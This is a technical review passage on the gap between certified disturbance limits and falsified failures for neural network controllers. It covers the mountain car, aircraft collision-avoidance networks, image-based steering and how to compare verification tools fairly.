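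Akinwande and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of BURNS, a 2025 algorithm for the same task, over five backward steps. For the cart with the rotating weight and the smallest network, BURNS found an inner set 1.7 times as large but took 33 seconds, compared with 9 for the new method. For the unicycle, BURNS found no set with nonzero volume, while the new method found one in two to three minutes. For attitude control, which has six state variables, BURNS failed with all three networks, while the new method succeeded in about an hour and a half for each.

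If the target is the unsafe set, FaBRIC's inner sets contain states that fail under every disturbance, including zero, so they do not identify a disturbance size that causes failure. Finding such a size requires an inner approximation of the states that fail under *some* disturbance, and FaBRIC only over-approximates that set.

Researchers have also extended the mean-value method to more complicated requirements. *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (2023) allows requirements that combine "for some" and "for every" in any order. In *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026) ask which starting states or parameters allow the system to reach a whole target region. They note that requiring the system to reach exactly the same state under every disturbance is usually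 too strict.

Their algorithm is a form of the paving described earlier for parameter ranges. It uses inner and outer approximations to prove that each box lies inside or outside the solution set. This could produce both a certified parameter range and a range proved unsafe in one computation, although none of their examples includes a neural network.

In one example, the goal is to find all points that stay at least 0.5 units away from a moving robot arm. Splitting only the space of points left 93% of it undecided after 0.17 seconds. Splitting the time interval as well reduced the undecided share to 9.2% in 5.3 seconds, and using smaller boxes reduced it further to 0.8% in 291 seconds.

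One of Goubault and colleagues' hand calculations contains an error. A vehicle drives at a speed between 0.99 and 1.01 and has to reach a position between 0.49 and 1 within half a second. They conclude that no starting position from −0.1 to 0 guarantees this. But a vehicle starting at 0 travels at least about 0.495 in that time, so it always reaches the target.

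## What the gap reveals

A gap between the certified limit and the smallest disturbance found to break the controller can come from a loose proof, a weak search or both. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) give one of the clearest examples in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, because they applied both a proof and a search to the same controller.

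### The mountain car

A car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its motor is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it must first roll back and forth to gain speed. At every step, its position p and speed v change as follows:

p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.0015(u(k) + w(k)) − 0.0025 cos(3p(k))

The network sets the command u to −1, 0 or 1, and the disturbance w is added to it. The cosine term represents gravity. The car can start at any position from −1.2 to 0.6 and any speed from −0.07 to 0.07, and it has to reach p = 0.6.

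Julian and Kochenderfer divided these states into 341,523 rectangular cells and used a network verifier to find every command the network can give in each cell. For each cell, they computed a polygon that contains all possible next states and counted every cell the polygon touches as reachable. The proof succeeds once the car can only be at the goal, which happened for disturbances up to 0.25.

In 10,000 simulations from random starting states, with a disturbance that always opposed the motor at full strength, the car reached the goal whenever the disturbance was below 0.5. Random disturbances did not change the longest time the car needed, so testing with random disturbances alone would not have suggested a limit.

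Julian and Kochenderfer attribute the gap partly to over-approximation and expect smaller cells to narrow it. The verifier found 344,127 possible commands for the 341,523 cells, so more than 99% of the cells have only one possible command, and the network analysis probably adds little error. By a rough estimate, rounding to whole cells adds more. If the cells divided both axes equally, each would span about 0.00024 in speed. Rounding could then add up to that much speed to a run that only touches the edge of a cell, which has the same effect as an extra disturbance of 0.16. The actual cells are smaller at low speeds, so the rounding error is smaller there.

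The upper figure of 0.5 may also be too high, because the strongest opposing disturbance is not always the worst. Suppose the car is at rest at p = 0.4 and the network commands full power to the right. A constant disturbance of −0.396 leaves the motor just strong enough to balance gravity, so the car never moves. At −0.45, the car rolls back and may gain enough speed to climb the hill. If the network does give that command there, the true limit is no higher than 0.396, and simulations that apply only full-strength disturbances can easily miss the failure.

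### A failed proof for an aircraft

Julian and Kochenderfer also analysed VerticalCAS, a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft in level flight. In a near collision, the two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The analysis covers the last 40 seconds before the aircraft meet and uses 3.65 million cells.

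The proof depends on how hard the pilot may accelerate up or down. The limit is g/8 when the networks give no warning, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. After an ordinary warning, the pilot accelerates at g/4 to g/3 until the aircraft reaches the advised climb or descent rate. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that no near collision can occur under these assumptions. When they allowed accelerations up to g/2, the computed set overlapped the near-collision region and the proof failed.

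That failure alone does not show that the aircraft could collide. Whenever a flight touches the edge of a cell, the method lets it continue from anywhere in the cell. Over 40 steps, these small jumps can add up to a path that no aircraft could fly. Showing danger would require a simulated flight that uses a permitted acceleration every second and ends in a near collision, and the paper reports no such flight.

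The proof also failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, but here Julian and Kochenderfer describe how a collision could happen. An aircraft slightly below another receives advice to descend, but its pilot keeps climbing for three more seconds and ends up above the other aircraft. The networks then advise climbing, just as the pilot starts to follow the old advice to descend. This cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet. Preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once was enough to restore the proof.

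A follow-up, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), relaxes the limits on acceleration and turning until the proof fails, which gives a certified limit for the pilot's behaviour. Its new model already allows accelerations of about g/2 after a warning, and the paper reports that networks trained on this model can be proved safe. These are different networks, so the result does not settle whether the earlier ones were safe at g/2. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) models the pilot's response as random, so its guarantees are probabilities rather than disturbance limits.

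### Two-sided results since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both numbers for a neural network controller as directly as the mountain car study. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) comes close by comparing proved steering bounds with simulated driving. Its networks steer a car from camera images, and the disturbances are fog, night and low sun. Each disturbance is a blend of a clear image and a degraded image of the same scene, with strength ranging from 0 (clear) to 1 (full disturbance). A verifier then bounds how far the steering can change at any strength in that range.

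To decide which steering errors are dangerous, they calculate how far an error would carry the car sideways. The car has 0.668 metres of room on each side of its lane. The calculation assumes that an error lasts for a fixed time, which they fitted to simulated drives on one of their two roads. The printed constants imply about 1.85 seconds. Because the tolerated error is inversely proportional to the square of this time, assuming 2.2 seconds would reduce the tolerated error by 29%. They prove the steering bound but use this fitted time to estimate whether the car would stay in its lane.

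The mobile-robot example in *Maximally Resilient Controllers* has no neural network. The robot misses its first target in a run with a disturbance above the limit of 0.0686. The paper presents this as a sharp transition but does not give the size of that disturbance, so the example does not show how narrow the gap is.

### The two parts of the gap

The gap is the sum of two distances:

smallest breaking disturbance − certified limit = (ε* − certified limit) + (smallest breaking disturbance − ε*)

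The distance from the certified limit to ε* comes from the tool's conservatism, and the distance from ε* to the smallest breaking disturbance found comes from the falsifier's weakness. An analyst normally knows only the total gap, not how it divides between the two. In the two-neuron loop, for example, there were gaps of 0.469 and 0.420, one caused by the tool's conservatism and the other by the falsifier's weakness.

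If a better analysis raises the certified limit, at least that much of the original gap came from the analysis tool, and if a better search lowers the smallest disturbance known to break the controller, at least the amount of that reduction came from the falsifier. The rest of the gap could come from either.

Suppose an analyst tests the two-neuron loop with plain intervals and the alternating push, which give a lower number of 0.061 and an upper number of 0.950. Switching to the linear relaxation with slope 1/2 raises the lower number to 0.354, and switching to the constant push reduces the upper number to 0.530. Of the original gap of 0.889, at least 0.293 therefore came from the tool and at least 0.420 from the falsifier. The remaining 0.176 also came from the tool, but the analyst could not know this without the exact solution.

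In the cruise-control example from Saoud and colleagues, the original gap ran from 0.0042 to 0.017. The better analysis method certified 0.0121, so by the same reasoning, at least 62% of that gap was due to the first method.

### Refining the sets

The most direct test for conservatism is to repeat the proof with smaller cells, more pieces or tighter network bounds. For the mountain car, halving the cell width in both directions would give about 1.4 million cells. If the certified limit then rose from 0.25 to 0.35, at least 0.10 of the gap would be due to the width of the original cells.

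Tighter sets do not always raise the limit by much. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analysed a vehicle with four state variables. Computing network bounds for smaller pieces cut the volume of the final box from 1.988 to 0.803. This 60% reduction shortens each side by only about 20% on average. The certified limit rises only if the box shrinks in the direction of the unsafe set.

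A refinement can even make the sets looser. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²). Many reachability tools replace such functions with Taylor polynomials, which are most accurate near one point. This function's Taylor series around x = 0 converges only for |x| below 0.2, because the function becomes infinite at the imaginary number 0.2i. For x between −1 and 1, an enclosure based on a degree-10 Taylor polynomial is 30 million times as wide as the true range, and higher degrees make it even wider.

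Chebyshev polynomials fit a function over a whole interval instead of around one point, as Taylor polynomials do. With the same degree, they give an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. In Xie and Alanwar's closed-loop tests, changing the type of polynomial turned some unknown results into proofs for the same plant and controller. The certified limit may therefore be far below ε* even if a higher Taylor degree does not raise it.

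### Enlarging the search

The falsifier can be tested similarly, by giving it more simulations, more control points or different starting states. If it then finds a smaller disturbance that breaks the controller, the earlier search was too weak. In the cruise-control example from *Maximally Resilient Controllers*, the largest disturbance that passed every sample fell more between 100 and 500 samples than between 10 and 100, which suggests that more samples would lower it again. But the controller changed with each sample, so these are not limits for one fixed controller.

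A larger search may still miss the most harmful kind of disturbance. Ghalan and colleagues found a steering network whose worst response occurred at an intermediate disturbance strength. The network had passed a check based on bounds for the captured conditions alone, and repeating the tests at full strength would not have revealed the problem. Letting the disturbance vary between zero and full opposition would be a useful extension for the mountain car.

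### Varying the horizon

Over a single step, proofs are often tight and the worst disturbance is easy to find. Repeating both calculations for longer horizons shows when the gap opens. For the two-neuron loop, the results are:

| Steps | Certified by plain intervals | True limit | Alternating push breaks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.650 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.530 | 0.950 |
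| 6 | no proof | 0.507 | 0.950 |

The undisturbed runs shrink towards zero, so the missing proof at six steps suggests that the analysis is conservative. The size of the breaking disturbance stays constant over longer horizons, even though the disturbance has more time to act. This suggests that the alternating push gains no effect from the extra steps, although it could also mean that the worst moment comes early.

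Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a bound that explains why the computed sets can grow so quickly. At time t, the distance from the edges of their box to any true run is at most

e^(ct) × starting width + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c) × (a × network error + b × disturbance width)

Here a and b measure how strongly commands and disturbances affect the plant, and c is the rate at which the computed box expands. If c is 1 per second, the factor (e^(ct) − 1)/c is 1.7 after one second and 147 after five. If c is negative, the factor levels off. The starting states and disturbances also spread out the true runs, so only the network error comes entirely from the tool. But because c describes the box rather than the plant, the box can expand exponentially even while the true runs converge.

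### Replaying a counterexample inside the computed sets

An analyst can find where the sets become too loose by scaling a breaking disturbance down to a size at which the proof failed, simulating it, and comparing the run with the computed set at each step. In the two-neuron loop, the proof using the linear relaxation with slope 1/2 fails at a disturbance size of 0.4. The table compares the sets from that proof with a run from x = 0.1 under a constant disturbance of 0.4.

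| Step | State in the run | Computed radius | Error carried over | Error added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.756 | 0.019 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.967 | 0.098 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 1.125 | 0.191 | 0.178 |

The analyst obtains the last column by restarting the tool at each step from an interval that extends only as far as the run. The rest of the difference is error carried over from earlier steps. Here the added error grows with the set, because the lines bounding each ReLU are farther apart over a wider interval. Better network bounds at steps 2 to 4 would therefore help more than a finer analysis of step 1. If nearly all the error were carried over, the analyst would instead look for an earlier step where it arose, or for a way of storing the sets that stops it from growing.

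In this loop, the run follows the exact edge of the reachable set. In a larger system, simulations may miss the edge, so part of the apparent error may be states that the loop can reach. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) similarly compares the volumes of certified sets with those of sampled states. Xie and Alanwar used sampling to find what still limited their method at high polynomial degrees, and traced it to the boxes that store part of each set.

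### Ratio or difference

One can express the gap as a difference or a ratio. For the mountain car, the difference is 0.25 and the ratio is 2. For the cruise control, with the better proof, the difference is 0.0049 and the ratio is 1.4.

A difference is useful for one system with known units, because an engineer can compare it with the disturbances expected in service. It can mislead when comparing cases whose limits differ greatly in size. A gap of 0.2 between 0.1 and 0.3 leaves the tolerance uncertain by a factor of three, but the same gap between 10.0 and 10.2 leaves an uncertainty of only 2%.

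A ratio doesn't depend on the units, but it becomes very large when the certified limit is close to zero. A proof up to 0.001 and a failure at 0.01 give a ratio of 10, even if real disturbances never exceed 0.0005, which the proof already covers. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose a vehicle has a nominal mass of 1,000 kg, with a proof up to 1,100 kg and a failure at 1,200 kg. The ratio is 2 for the extra mass but 1.09 for the total mass. Measuring a disturbance by its energy, which is proportional to the square of its size, turns a ratio of 2 into 4.

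Even when the ratio is close to 1, the true limit may not lie between the certified size and the attack size. *ProCerDCL* (2026) tests image classifiers after a compiler has optimised them. For two compilers, it reports median certified sizes of 0.91 and 0.87 times the size of a successful attack, but the certified size was below the attack size for only 57% and 64% of the images. The certificate is only probabilistic, so the certified size can exceed the attack size and cannot serve as the lower end of the gap.

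### Comparing tools fairly

Certified limits from two tools are comparable only if both tools analysed the same closed loop with the same starting set, disturbances and horizon. In the two-neuron loop, the linear relaxation with slope 1/2 certifies a limit of 0.354 for starting states within 0.1 of zero and 0.25 for starting states within 1 of zero, while the true limit falls only from 0.530 to 0.5. If two tools used different starting sets, a reader could mistake the difference in their results for a difference in quality.

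The time limit can also change the ranking. In the vehicle example from Harapanahalli and colleagues, a method that cuts sets only where they grow too wide reached a volume of 0.986 in 2.6 seconds, while one with a fixed partition reached 0.803 in 4.3 seconds. Under a three-second limit, only the first would finish. With five seconds, the fixed partition would give the tighter result at these settings, but with a stricter width limit the first method reached 0.787 in 3.3 seconds. A comparison should therefore give each tool's developers the same opportunity to tune it, or report results for several time limits.

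A difference between two methods' results is easier to explain when the methods differ in only one operation. Xie and Alanwar compare two methods that store and simplify sets in the same way and differ only in which polynomials they substitute for nonlinear functions. If the plant's equations are already polynomials, neither method needs this substitution, so both should give identical sets, and they did in all 280 paired runs on two such plants.

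### Easier to analyse or safer

A new controller can have a higher certified limit without being any safer. Consider another network for the two-neuron loop:

N₂(x) = ReLU(1 − x/2) − 1

For every state in the safe region, the input of this ReLU is at least 0.5, so the neuron is always active and N₂(x) = −x/2. The original network gives the same commands there. But the linear relaxation is exact for an always-active neuron, so it certifies 0.530 instead of 0.354. The certified limit rises by 50%, while the true limit and every breaking disturbance stay the same.

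Network design has similar effects. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* notes that the computed sets become highly conservative as networks grow. Ghalan and colleagues found that, with the same number of neurons, deeper networks had certified bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower ones. A shallow network may therefore have a higher certified limit only because the verifier can compute tighter bounds for it.

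Training can also make a network easier to analyse. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) compares several ways of training networks that control robots from camera images. The verifier's output ranges were a few action units wide after training on whole sets of inputs, but hundreds of units wide after the other kinds of training. In sampled tests, however, adversarial training, which uses deliberately difficult individual inputs, gave a similar spread of actions to set-based training. The tighter ranges therefore do not show that the set-trained network responds much less to disturbances.

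In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, performance without disturbances stayed about the same after training for tighter reachable sets. Under larger disturbances, planning with the resulting models and reachability constraints succeeded more often than ordinary planning with ordinary models. The comparison changes both the model and the planner, so some of the improvement may come from the constraints rather than the training.

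A new controller certainly tolerates larger disturbances than an old one if its certified limit is above the smallest disturbance known to break the old one. If the two controllers' gaps overlap, a higher certified limit doesn't prove that the new controller tolerates more. Neither does a higher breaking disturbance, because the new controller may just be harder to falsify.

### A ceiling for every controller

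The plant also limits how large a disturbance any controller can handle. Consider a plant with one state, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), whose motor can push by at most 0.5 in either direction. The controller has to choose u before it knows w, so a disturbance of size ε can always move the state at least ε away from zero. From x = ε, the next state can reach 2.2ε − 0.5 even if the motor pushes back as hard as it can. This is greater than ε when ε is above 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417. The disturbance can then push the state farther from zero at every step, and no controller can keep it in a bounded region.

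Trodden and colleagues extend this argument to linear plants with several state variables. They choose a direction, given by an eigenvector of the transposed plant matrix, in which the plant multiplies the state by a factor λ at every step. Let X, U and W be how far the safe region, the motor's effect and the basic disturbance set extend in that direction. If λ is positive, the sets are symmetrical and λX is greater than U, the ceiling is

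U/(λW) if λ is at least 1

((1 − λ)X + U)/W if λ is below 1

For an unstable plant, with λ above 1, the size of the safe region doesn't affect the ceiling, and a larger region only delays failure. For a stable plant, a larger safe region raises the ceiling because it takes a larger disturbance to push the state to the edge.

The ceiling can replace a loose upper bound from falsification. In the two-neuron loop, the network's commands never exceed 0.5 in size within the safe region. If this is also the motor's limit, the formula for four steps gives a ceiling of 0.625, which lowers the upper bound of 0.950 from the alternating push without further simulation. The present network tolerates 0.530, so no retrained or replacement network could improve on it by more than 18% over four steps. Over an unlimited horizon, the ceiling is 0.5, which the present network already reaches.

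The formulas do not always give the lowest possible ceiling. Trodden and colleagues compared them with exact values from an exhaustive search. For a double integrator, one formula was exact over a range of horizons, but its value for an unlimited horizon was slightly too high. In other cases the difference was larger.

The proof also gives an attack on the controller. At each step, the disturbance pushes at full strength in the direction the state already lies, measured along the chosen eigenvector. Above the ceiling, this eventually forces the state out of the safe region whatever the controller does. Below the ceiling, the same attack can be used to search for violations when a neural network controls a linear plant. This takes little compute, but it may fail to find a violation.

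Controllers from one family can exceed the limit for another. In the cruise-control example from *Maximally Resilient Controllers*, with 100 sampled disturbance sequences, replacing the linear controller with a quadratic one raised the estimated limit from 0.0367 to 0.078. The figure caption gives 0.045 instead of 0.078, but both values are above the linear controller's limit. A neural network could in principle have an even higher limit.
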